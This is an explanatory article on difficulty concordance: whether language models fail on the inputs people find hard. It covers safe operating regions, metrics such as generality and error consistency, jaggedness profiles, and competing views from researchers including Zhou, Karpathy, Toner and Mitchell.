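# Difficulty concordance: whether language models fail on the inputs people find hard

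## What it means for errors to follow human difficulty

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a language model succeeds on inputs that people find easy and fails on inputs that they find hard. If concordance were perfect, the model would get every input below some level of human difficulty right and every input above it wrong. The opposite pattern is difficulty discordance, in which a model solves inputs that people find hard and fails on some that they find easy.

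*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with addition. Early language models failed at sums as simple as "20 + 183", but this did little harm because they failed so often that nobody used them for sums. A few generations later, models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and people began to treat them as calculators, for instance when converting units. Errors on simple sums could now mislead them. A user who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers has good reason to trust its answer to "Add 3913 and 92", and may not notice if the answer isn't 4005. The same model may get the sum right if the user types "3913 + 92 =" instead, or repeats the original request.

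The later models were far better at addition on average, but users were worse off in one respect. They had known to distrust every answer from the early models, and now they could no longer tell which answers to distrust.

### Safe operating regions

That user lacked a safe operating region, which is a range of inputs that people can recognise in advance and in which the model almost never errs or someone reliably catches its errors.

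A model can provide such a region at either end of the difficulty scale. At the easy end, the model might never make a mistake. For addition, this could cover every sum of numbers under five digits. At the hard end, the model might always decline. A user who asked for a 100-digit sum would then lose a few seconds but never get a wrong answer. In between, the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the user has to check. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) includes both ends in its "safe operating area", where a user gets either a correct answer or an "I don't know".

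A human checker can widen the safe region, because an input can belong to it even if the model sometimes fails on it, provided that the failure is obvious to whoever reads the answer. If a model unscrambles a word, anyone can compare the letters and see whether the answer fits. If it names the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea, in Spain, most people would need a map and population figures to find a mistake.

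A user needs a way to recognise safe inputs before the answer arrives, because a list of inputs the model has already got right does not help with the next one. Topic, length or a confidence score from the model could serve this purpose. Human difficulty is convenient because anyone who reads a question already has a rough sense of how hard it is.

Concordance does not guarantee a safe region, meaning a range of difficulty in which the model's answers need no checking. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of the easiest questions correctly, half of the middling ones and 5 percent of the hardest. Its errors follow difficulty closely, but a user who stops checking its answers to the easiest questions will accept about one wrong answer in twenty. A second model might answer everything correctly up to the midpoint of the difficulty scale and get a random half of the questions right above it. Difficulty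 doesn't predict its errors within the upper half, but the whole lower half is safe. The first model might suit someone who wants a rough forecast of success, but someone who wants to stop checking part of the work needs the second.

### Hard to the eye, hard in practice, hard for the model

"Human difficulty" can mean two quantities. One is perceived difficulty, which is how likely people think a person is to fail on an input. Zhou and colleagues surveyed people about this and fitted the replies to a scale from 0 to 100, where a score is the failure rate expected of an average person. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores about 35, unscrambling "efe" scores about 18, and a question about the missing reagents in a chemical reaction scores just under 100.

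Measured difficulty is how often people get an input wrong, or how long they take to answer it. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning, measures each question's difficulty by the error rate of a nationwide cohort of exam candidates.

Perceived and measured difficulty often agree, but they differ widely on one well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball; how much is the ball? Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, asked respondents what share of other people would solve it. Those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92 percent, and those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. Both guesses were far too high, so the puzzle looks easier than it is, especially to people who get it wrong. Respondents did much better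 on a puzzle of the same form, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No tempting wrong answer comes to mind for that puzzle, so people do the arithmetic.

Difficulty for the model is how often the model fails on the input, which is different from both of these quantities. A pair of word puzzles shows how it can differ from perceived difficulty. In a collection of hand-picked examples accompanying their study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues report that o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024, unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence". Given "myyum", it answered "mummy", which needs three m's where the puzzle has two; the correct answer was "yummy". Hardly anyone would expect the model to solve the nineteen-letter puzzle and fail the five-letter one. The pair shows that such cases exist, but not how common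 they are.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares people and models on puzzles that ask for words meeting a spelling constraint. Human solvers found "loll" 83.4 percent of the time, while the models missed it 98.3 percent of the time. The split is almost the same for "illicit", another word with a doubled consonant. Because the study measured human success rates, the finding that people do well on words the models usually miss doesn't depend on intuition about which words are easy.

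Any measure of human difficulty also depends on which people it is based on. The chemistry question scores near 100 because Zhou and colleagues recruited mostly non-experts, and a working chemist would rate it much easier. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that many comparisons with "human level" rest on a narrow population, and propose calibrating difficulty against the whole world's population. That makes results from different tests comparable, but it is less useful to a chemist, who will go by what looks hard to chemists. Averages can mislead even within one group. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, looked at ten pictures from an image-recognition dataset and found that confidence about the same picture varied widely from person to person.

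Jaggedness is a broader and more popular term for uneven ability. A jagged system does well on some tasks and badly on others, relative to people, even though the tasks look alike to people. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence". He wrote in 2024 that some things work extremely well while others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". The Indian Express, which quotes him, gives an example from the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman, who told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

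Jaggedness and discordance overlap but are not the same. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at geography is jagged, but its errors within each subject could still fall on the harder questions. A user who knew about the weakness in geography could then use a question's difficulty to judge how likely the model was to answer it correctly. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) argues that until researchers know which intermediate quantities a task requires, and whether the system computes and keeps them, "jagged" only describes the system's performance and does not explain it.

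### How developers train models, and how models answer

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage could change which inputs the model gets wrong. They start with a base model, which Zhou and colleagues call a "raw" model. This is a network that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or something that no one could read as an answer.

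Scaling means training with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data and more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, came in sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model follow requests. Developers show the model examples of good replies, or have people compare replies and then adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. Zhou and colleagues use the wider term "shaping", which also includes filters that moderate a model's output. Meta released its LLaMA-2 models in both base and tuned "chat" versions, and researchers can use pairs like these to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size.

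A reasoning-trained model has had another round of training, usually by reinforcement learning. It attempts problems with checkable answers, such as thousands of math problems, and the training strengthens the methods that led to right answers. The model learns to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. o1-preview was an early example. Some later models, including the Qwen 3 family, can run with this reasoning on or off, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares each model with itself in these two modes.

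However it was trained, a model builds its reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At zero, the software always chooses the most probable piece, and at higher settings it chooses less probable ones more often. Many products run above zero, so a model can get a sum wrong and then get the same sum right a minute later. Sampling randomness here means a change in the answer when exactly the same input runs again. Prompt sensitivity means a change in correctness when someone words the same question differently, as with "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =".

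Model outputs are sampled randomly, so one right answer is weak evidence that a model will reliably get that input right. A model that fails on a sum in one run out of twenty will still pass three runs in a row about 86 percent of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) addresses this problem in safety testing by running the same prompt many times with the model and settings fixed. Repeated runs of elementary tasks and close variants of them can show a model's reliability floor, which is how consistently it solves problems that should be easy for it.

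Each run ends in a correct, incorrect or avoidant response. Avoidant responses are those that give no answer: a refusal, a hedge, an explanation of why the model cannot help, or the stray text that base models often produce. Many tests count only correct answers and treat the other two outcomes alike, although the difference matters to users. Suppose one model gets 70 questions out of 100 right and the other 30 wrong, while a second gets 60 right, declines 35 and gets 5 wrong. The first scores higher, but the second gives users a sixth as many wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues would call the second model more prudent, because they count both correct and avoidant responses as prudent.

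### Choosing which answers to check

Difficulty concordance matters mostly when people can't check every answer. They use a model partly to save themselves work, so they need a rule for which answers to check, and the most natural rule is to check the ones that looked hard.

The number of errors people catch by checking the hardest-looking questions depends on where the errors are, even when the model's accuracy is the same. Suppose an office receives 1,000 answers from a model that is 95 percent accurate, so 50 are wrong, and the staff have time to check 100. If all 50 errors are among the 100 hardest-looking questions, checking those catches every one. If the errors are scattered without regard to difficulty, it catches about five. If they are all on easy-looking questions, it catches none, which is worse than checking 100 answers at random.

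*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic model around this point, in which adoption and productivity depend on both average quality and whether users can tell where a system is reliable, so a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively. Gans adds that users care most about rare but serious failures in the highest-stakes settings, such as law, medicine and finance.

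People also rely on a sense of difficulty earlier, when they decide what to give a model. A person and a model can do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity, but each has to take the inputs that suit them. Users who misjudge the model may trust it too much or too little. After seeing it solve a hard problem, they may stop checking its answers to easy ones, as with the sums. If they instead see it get an easy question wrong, they may conclude that it can't do anything harder and keep doing work by hand that the model would have done well.

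## How agreement between human difficulty and model errors is measured

To test whether a model's errors follow human difficulty, researchers need a difficulty score for each input, a record of which inputs the model got right, and a measure of how well the two match. The choice of score and measure affects the result, and some common choices can make a model look concordant even when there is almost no range of difficulty where users can rely on it.

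### Where a difficulty score comes from

The easiest difficulty scores to obtain are computed from features of the input. Zhou and colleagues counted the carries in a sum and the letters in an anagram. For questions about cities, they used how obscure the named city was, and for tasks that transform a text, they combined its length with the number of single-character edits between input and output. They compared candidate features with survey answers and kept the ones that best matched what people expected to find hard. Anyone can compute these features for a new input before a model answers it.

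A single feature leaves out everything else that makes an input hard. A letter count, for example, gives every seven-letter anagram the same score, although an anagram is also harder if the word is rare or the letters are badly scrambled. One way to check a feature is to see whether people fail more often on the inputs it scores as harder. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, gave 23 mazes to 496 people and scored each maze's difficulty from its structure. About 13 percent of the people failed more on the mazes scored as easier than on those scored as harder. They may have used strategies that suited only some mazes, or the scores may have missed part of what makes a maze hard. The same two explanations are possible when a language model's errors don't increase with a feature's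 difficulty scores. Scales that rate each input on several cognitive demands leave less out.

Ratings measure perceived difficulty directly, so they include misjudgements like those about the bat and the ball. Zhou and colleagues use scores from 0 to 100 that combine ratings with features of the inputs. Human judgements set the order of the science questions. In the other four kinds of task, a feature sets the order, and ratings are used only to convert that feature into an expected failure rate. A sum that scores 65 therefore has more carries than one that scores 35, even if it looks easier in other ways. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between scores.

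With error rates from real examinees, researchers don't have to guess how well people do on a question. *KCSAT-ML* uses error rates from the mathematics papers of South Korea's college entrance exam, which hundreds of thousands of people sit each year. In classical test theory, the older of two main approaches to educational measurement, a question's difficulty is the share of examinees who get it right. The newer approach, item response theory, estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. This requires a record of who answered what, but the Korean statistics give only a total for each question. AI researchers often apply item response theory to the answers of models instead of people. The resulting difficulty estimates depend on the models being studied, so they can't show whether those models fail where people do.

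The exam rates predict models' accuracy better than the examiners' judgement, as measured by the points they assigned, but both leave most of the variation in average model accuracy from question to question unexplained. When models answer without reasoning first, the rates explain 27 percent of this variation and the points explain 15 percent. When models reason first, the rates explain 18 percent and the points explain 5 percent.

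The exam data are also thinnest for easy questions, where a safe region would have to be. Published rates cover 339 of the 664 questions, and the rest are generally easier. *KCSAT-ML* classes a question as easy if no more than half of the examinees got it wrong, so an "easy" question can still be one that many people missed. Where examinees had chosen from a list of answers, the models had to produce their own, so the human rates only approximate the difficulty of the version the models saw.

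Completion time can show differences in difficulty between tasks that people nearly always get right eventually. A careful adult might add two 2-digit numbers and two 20-digit numbers correctly, but the second sum takes much longer. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task models can complete without written reasoning, measured by the time humans need for it. It also includes a separate analysis that uses only real human solve times, which is a useful check because an estimated time is closer to a rating than to a measurement. Time is a poor guide to difficulty when a task is long but simple, such as copying out a list of names, or when a tempting wrong answer comes quickly, as "10 cents" does in the bat-and-ball problem.

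### A score for concordance

Once every input has a difficulty score, researchers can plot the model's success rate against difficulty. Under perfect concordance, the curve is a step, dropping from complete success to complete failure at a single difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues devised a metric for how close a curve is to a step. They call it generality because they regard an agent as fully general if it solves every task up to some difficulty. Zhou and colleagues adopted it as their measure of difficulty concordance.

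The calculation starts from ψ(h), the success rate on inputs of difficulty h. The area under the curve is the model's capability:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the inputs that the model got right. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, that average is exactly half of Ψ. If a model has the same capability but some of its successes lie further up the scale, the average is higher. The metric turns this excess into a spread, S, and generality is the inverse of the spread:

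S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality = 1/S

Spread has the same units as difficulty. If the success curve follows a normal distribution, falling slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, the spread equals that distribution's standard deviation. It then measures the width of the difficulty range over which the model goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. A curve that drops in a single step has no such range, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Zhou and colleagues convert the generality x to a score between 0 and 100 by computing x/(x + 1) × 100. They calculate this score once counting only correct answers as successes, and once counting both correct and avoidant answers.

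Four imaginary models show how the metric behaves. Each answers the same number of questions at ten levels of difficulty, every level is one unit wide, and each model gets 70 percent right overall:

- The *step* model gets the seven easiest levels right and the other three wrong.
- The *flat* model gets 70 percent right at every level.
- The *inverted* model gets the three easiest levels wrong and the other seven right.
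- The *sloping* model falls in a straight line from 100 percent at the easiest level to 40 percent at the hardest.

Capability is 7 for all of them, so Ψ² is 49. For the sloping model, multiplying each level's success rate by the difficulty at its midpoint and summing gives an M of 29.5, so its spread is √(2 × 29.5 − 49), or about 3.16. The table shows the results alongside the Spearman rank correlation between difficulty and success, which depends only on how the levels rank on each measure. The correlation runs from −1, when every step up in difficulty lowers the success rate, to +1, when every step up raises it.

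| Model | Spread | Generality | Rescaled to 0–100 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | infinite | 100 | −0.80 |
| Flat | 4.58 | 0.22 | 18 | undefined |
| Inverted | 6.48 | 0.15 | 13 | +0.80 |
| Sloping | 3.16 | 0.32 | 24 | −1.00 |

The rank correlation puts the sloping model first because its success rate drops at every level. But that model's safe region covers only the easiest level. It gets one answer in fifteen wrong at the second level and one in five wrong at the fourth. The step model is safe across seven levels, but its correlation is only −0.80 because its success rate stays the same across them while difficulty rises. The generality metric reverses the ranking by a wide margin.

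Grouping inputs before calculating a correlation can also make the relationship look stronger than it is. Zhou and colleagues sorted their inputs into 30 bins of equal size and correlated the average success in each bin with difficulty. Averaging hides the differences between inputs in the same bin, so the correlation across bins can be near −1 even if the difficulty score, like the Korean error rates, explains only a modest part of the results on individual questions.

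One weakness of the generality metric is that it doesn't measure the size of the safe region. A hypothetical fifth model gets every question right at the four easiest levels and half of the questions right at each of the other six, so it is also 70 percent correct. Its spread is 3, which rescales to 25. This is barely above the sloping model's 24, although the fifth model has four safe levels and the sloping model has only one. Finding a safe region therefore requires checking the error rates at the easy end of the curve as well as the summary score. Zhou and colleagues recommend reading their indicators alongside such a breakdown.

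The rescaled score also depends on the units of difficulty. If the same ten levels ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the sloping model would score 3 instead of 24, and the flat model 2 instead of 18. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other models tested on the same difficulty scale.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a normalised version that does not depend on units. It compares a model's spread with the spreads of a flat model and an inverted model of the same capability. Scores run from +1 for a step, through 0 for a flat curve, to −1 for a fully inverted one. The sloping model gets about 0.72. This version also makes discordance easier to see, because the flat and inverted models, which are only five points apart on the 0–100 scale, score 0 and −1 here. People themselves averaged only 0.31 when solving the mazes and 0.45 in a group of 48 who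 completed series of letters. A model whose errors follow such a scale as loosely as people's do would therefore get a middling score.

The letter series also provided an early example of machine discordance. Two of the twelve programs that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared with people worked by looking for arithmetic progressions. They solved some hard series that fit this pattern but failed on easier ones that followed a different, simple rule. Both programs were highly capable but had lower generality than most people.

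### Agreement on individual errors

Error consistency measures whether two decision-makers, such as a person and a model, fail on the same inputs more often than expected from their accuracies alone. It doesn't require a difficulty scale. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare people with image-recognition systems.

Some overlap is inevitable. Two decision-makers who are both right 90 percent of the time will agree on most inputs even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement to expect by chance is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong:

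expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 70 of the same 100 questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 49 questions and both wrong on about 9. This is the expected agreement of 58 percent, and it gives a κ of about 0. If they fail on the same 30 questions, they agree on all 100 and κ is 1. If they never fail on the same question, they agree on only 40 and κ is −0.43, the lowest value these accuracies allow.

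κ can be calculated between each of the four imaginary models and a person who gets the seven easiest levels right and the rest wrong. It is 1 for the step model, 0 for the flat model, −0.43 for the inverted model and about 0.33 for the sloping model. The generality metric puts these models in the same order. The two measures can rank models differently when real people make errors that difficulty doesn't explain, since a model could share those errors or make different ones at the same level of difficulty.

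Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers failed on different pictures than people did. In one experiment, people and networks named objects in pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between pairs of people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, whose developers modelled it on the primate visual system, agreed with people no more than ResNet-50 did, and the two networks had a κ of 0.71 with each other. For a model's κ with people, 0.33 is a better reference point than 1, because people also differ from each other in which inputs they get wrong.

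A more recent comparison found the same mismatch at nearly equal accuracy. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, tested video models on whether two objects in a simulated scene would touch. The best model was right 73.2 percent of the time and people 74.2 percent, but the model's majority prediction differed from people's on 26.4 percent of the scenes. The majority predictions of two halves of the human group differed on only 4.8 percent. The corresponding kappas were 0.48 and 0.91. The kappa of 0.91 is much higher than the 0.33 for pairs of people partly because it compares the majority votes of large groups, in which individual mistakes cancel out.

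High error consistency does not guarantee safety, because a model that copied one person's errors exactly would also copy that person's slips on easy sums. Geirhos and colleagues add that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient to show that two systems use the same strategy. Two unrelated methods can both fail on a blurred picture, for example.

### Profiles across tasks

Jaggedness requires a different measure because it includes unevenness between tasks as well as within them. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes jaggedness profiles, which compare a model with a human population on each of a set of tasks. The tasks might be cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the jobs people give to models.

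For each task, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation. The resulting z-score measures how far the model is above or below the average person, relative to how much people vary. Morris and colleagues cap it, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extremely superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across tasks. It is 0 for a model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them.

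Morris and colleagues give a worked example with two tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 points on a mathematics competition where human participants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives it a z-score of 1.99. It solved 41 percent of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where people averaged 64.2 percent, for a z-score of −1.02. Its index across the two tests is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, and its index fell to 0.91. The paper uses these numbers to illustrate the method and leaves measuring real models to later work.

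The results depend heavily on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues describe as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from ordinary participants. If the mathematics baseline came from the general public, the model's z-score in mathematics would be much higher and its profile would look more jagged.

A profile also can't show which inputs within a task are safe. The step, flat, inverted and sloping models all score 70 percent, so they would all have the same z-score, even though the step model is safe on easy questions and the inverted model gets all the easiest ones wrong. A profile helps someone decide which kinds of work to give a model, but deciding which answers to check within that work requires a measure of agreement for individual inputs or levels of difficulty.

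### Too few errors to measure

All of these measures run into trouble when a model makes very few errors. Without errors, there is nothing to compare with difficulty.

High accuracy most obviously affects measures based on slopes. *KCSAT-ML* fits a line to each model's error rate against the examinees' error rate, in addition to calculating Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain, a score for how reasoning shifts a model's failures between easy and hard questions. A slope near 1 means that the model's errors rise as fast as people's do, and the most accurate models have slopes below 0.4 when they reason. But high accuracy by itself lowers the slope. If a model got only 1 percent of questions wrong, and every error fell in the hardest tenth, the slope would be only about 0.05, even though its errors would follow difficulty almost as closely as possible. Gemini 3 Pro, with its reasoning set high,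 scored 99.4 percent on the 339 Korean questions, so it got about two wrong, which is too few to fit a meaningful line.

Error consistency shrinks in the same way. If a person gets 70 of 100 questions right and a model gets 99 right, κ is only about 0.05 even when the model's one error is on a question the person also missed. If the model makes no errors, κ is 0, the same as for a model whose errors are unrelated to the person's. Geirhos and colleagues therefore restrict the method to tests on which accuracy is neither perfect nor at the level of guessing.

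The rescaled generality metric has the opposite bias. On the ten-level scale, a model whose errors are spread evenly over all levels, and so are unrelated to difficulty, scores 18 at 70 percent accuracy and 50 at 99 percent. A model that is right 1 percent of the time at random also scores 50. The difference in score between a very weak model and a moderately good one therefore reflects both their accuracy and where their errors fall.

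Jaggedness profiles have a less obvious version of the problem. A model with full marks on both tests that Morris and colleagues use would get z-scores of about 2.5 for mathematics and 1.6 for puzzles, because the maximum score is further above the human average on the mathematics test. Its jaggedness index would be about 0.47, even though it had no weakness on either test.

Researchers can get more errors by using harder questions, but they learn little from those errors about easy ones. They can also test many more easy inputs, run each one repeatedly, or plot success against human completion time down to tasks that take people seconds. Someone who wants to find a safe region needs an upper limit on the error rate for easy inputs, and that limit depends on how many the test contains. *KCSAT-ML* has 148 questions in its easy group. If a model got all of them right, its true error rate on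 similar questions could still be as high as 2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that a model errs on fewer than one in a thousand easy questions, researchers would need it to answer about 3,000 of them without a mistake.

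## Four views on where language models fail

Researchers mostly agree that language models sometimes fail on inputs people find easy, but they disagree about why and whether this will last. Some blame what developers optimise for. Others think that these errors are disappearing as models improve, or that different things are hard for models than for people and their performance will stay uneven. Still others argue that errors don't need to follow human difficulty, so long as users know where the errors are. These views overlap, and Andrej Karpathy, for example, has argued for parts of two of them.

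### Developers optimise for the wrong thing

Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues think that scaling and instruction tuning, the usual ways of improving a model, have not produced a range of easy inputs on which models are reliable. They accept that inputs people find easy are, on the whole, easier for models too.

Wout Schellaert, a co-author of the study, argues against leaving users to check the answers. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, he says that people "tend to rely too much on models" and cannot recognise wrong answers at different levels of difficulty. He concludes that developers have to rethink how they design and build general-purpose AI, especially for high-risk uses.

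Training toward the wrong objective could leave errors on easy questions unfixed. Developers compare models by average scores on difficult tests, and a few easy errors barely affect an average. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions and gets 198 of the 200 easiest right, but only 160 of the 400 hardest. Fixing both easy errors would raise its score by 0.2 percentage points, while getting 40 more of the hardest questions right would raise it by 4 points. A developer who wants a higher score will work on the hard questions, even if the two easy errors do more harm because nobody thinks to check for them. *Jagged Intelligence*, a post on Salesforce's research blog, similarly argues that average results on challenging benchmarks hide how badly models can do on simpler tasks that the field regards as solved.

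Zhou and colleagues later collected examples from four models that they could not include in the study: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These models still failed on some easy inputs and still changed their answers when the wording changed. They also attempted tasks beyond their ability instead of declining, so users have no safe region among hard inputs either. This evidence is anecdotal, and all four models date from 2024. The argument also has a gap, because errors in models trained in the usual way don't show that another objective would remove them. To show that, someone would have to train a model for that objective and test it.

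### Easy errors are a shrinking remainder

Zhou and colleagues concede that models generally do best where people do best. On the optimistic view, errors on easy inputs are exceptions to this pattern, and each generation of models should make fewer of them.

People assume difficulty concordance more often than they argue for it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, a critic of the assumption, gives several examples in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The clearest is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chart plots the growth in computing power behind successive models. Aschenbrenner labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and continues the line up to an automated AI researcher. These labels imply difficulty concordance, because calling a model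 a smart high schooler is informative only if the model can do nearly everything younger children can.

Toner finds the same assumption in talk of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could take over any remote job without the employer having to adapt. Other people expect AI systems to automate AI research and then fix whatever they are still bad at. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they describe a similar possibility, that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and eliminate its relative weaknesses.

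Karpathy was also optimistic when he introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post on 25 July 2024. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick replied three minutes later that he and his co-authors had already written about a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper on an experiment with consultants. They meant that AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that are "though seemingly similar in difficulty level". Karpathy answered that he might have come across their phrase, and O'Toole thinks it probably inspired his.

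In his post *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy listed some embarrassing failures. Leading models said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. Karpathy called these "not fundamental issues", but he did not expect scaling alone to fix them. He thought models mainly lacked "cognitive self-knowledge", and that developers would need more sophisticated methods in the later stages of training to supply it.

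Some later developments fit this optimism. Models used to be notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", but Karpathy (2026) says in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that developers have since patched the problem. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that GPT-5 held up much better than the less capable Qwen3-32B on one type of instruction. Famous failures may also make models look worse than they are, because people share the silly answers and not the thousands of easy questions that the same model got right. Many of the silly answers also come from weaker models. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy complains that people who tried a free version of ChatGPT judged AI by models that were already out of date.

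But a patch can remove a famous example without fixing others like it. Karpathy follows the strawberry story with a newer failure, a version of the puzzle about whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Better evidence that such failures are becoming rarer would come from testing increasingly capable models on easy questions that developers had no chance to train on.

### Models have a difficulty scale of their own

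By November 2025, Karpathy had an explanation of unevenness that gives less reason to expect it to fade. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, starts from the computers of the 1980s. To predict which jobs those computers would take over, the best question was whether someone could write down exact rules for the work, as with typing or bookkeeping. The best question now, he argues, is whether a computer can check the result, because a model can then practise the task. Practice has three requirements:

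- The model can start a new attempt.
- It can make a large number of attempts efficiently.
- Some automatic process can reward each attempt.

Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions, so models improve quickly at them, possibly beyond the best human experts. On other tasks, a model has to rely on imitating people or on abilities that happen to carry over from its other training. Creative and strategic work lags for this reason, as do tasks that mix knowledge of the world with common sense. Karpathy writes that this is "what's driving the 'jagged' frontier of progress in LLMs".

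Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, contrasts the pressures that shaped human brains and language models. Human brains evolved to keep a tribe alive in the jungle, whereas language models are trained to imitate text, solve math puzzles for rewards and get votes on a site where people compare chatbots. If he is right, a task's difficulty for a model depends largely on how much the model could practise it, and there is little reason for that to match human difficulty. He adds that human intelligence is uneven too, in its own way. He also thinks developers make models more uneven by building training exercises that closely resemble the benchmarks, so that models become especially good at whatever the benchmarks measure.

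Verifiability can't be the whole explanation, because models have failed at sums and at counting the r's in "strawberry", and a few lines of code can check both. Karpathy has since added that performance also depends on whether AI companies care enough about a task to train for it. For example, he thinks GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI decided to include a large amount of chess data, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress.

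With two factors, the account fits more cases but is harder to test. Whenever a model fails at something a computer could easily check, Karpathy can say that developers neglected it, and outsiders rarely know what the training included. The account would be more convincing if it predicted failures from a known set of training tasks. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* adds that, in practice, checking a model's work might be harder than training the model, partly because models give different answers when someone repeats a question.

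The account also leaves open whether the unevenness is permanent. Karpathy thinks people can make almost any task checkable to some extent, for example by having several models judge a piece of writing. Models would then stay uneven only as long as some tasks were harder to check than others, or less worth a company's money.

Toner expects unevenness to persist for a wider set of reasons. She agrees that it matters whether results can be checked, and gives the example of arranging children's summer camps, which isn't intellectually demanding but offers no clear signal of success. Some work also depends on context that nobody can paste into a model. A colleague of hers who manages grants at Georgetown University, for example, has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. In other settings, such as military ones, an adversary is trying to make the system fail.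 Physical work is harder still for AI, and so are many desk jobs that go better with an occasional visit in person.

She accepts that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, and her claim is mainly about how it gets there. She compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. Everything ends up at one temperature, but hot and cold patches swirl around for a long time first.

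Most of Toner's reasons concern which kinds of work models will do well. They could all be correct even if, within each kind of work, models failed only on the hardest cases. Her one example that bears more directly on difficulty is that leading models in 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly, yet struggled to tell whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that the "puzzling, unhumanlike failures" of language models "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". A model that beats people at advanced mathematics can still fail at an elementary-school problem, or answer a question in one wording but struggle with it in another. People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but she says this doesn't hold for AI. François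 Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in The Indian Express, similarly describes AI as "a lot of different skills" without general intelligence.

Mitchell attributes the problem to models learning by passively predicting the next piece of text, whereas people are curious, act on the world and care about the consequences. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". In 2024, Karpathy had said almost the opposite.

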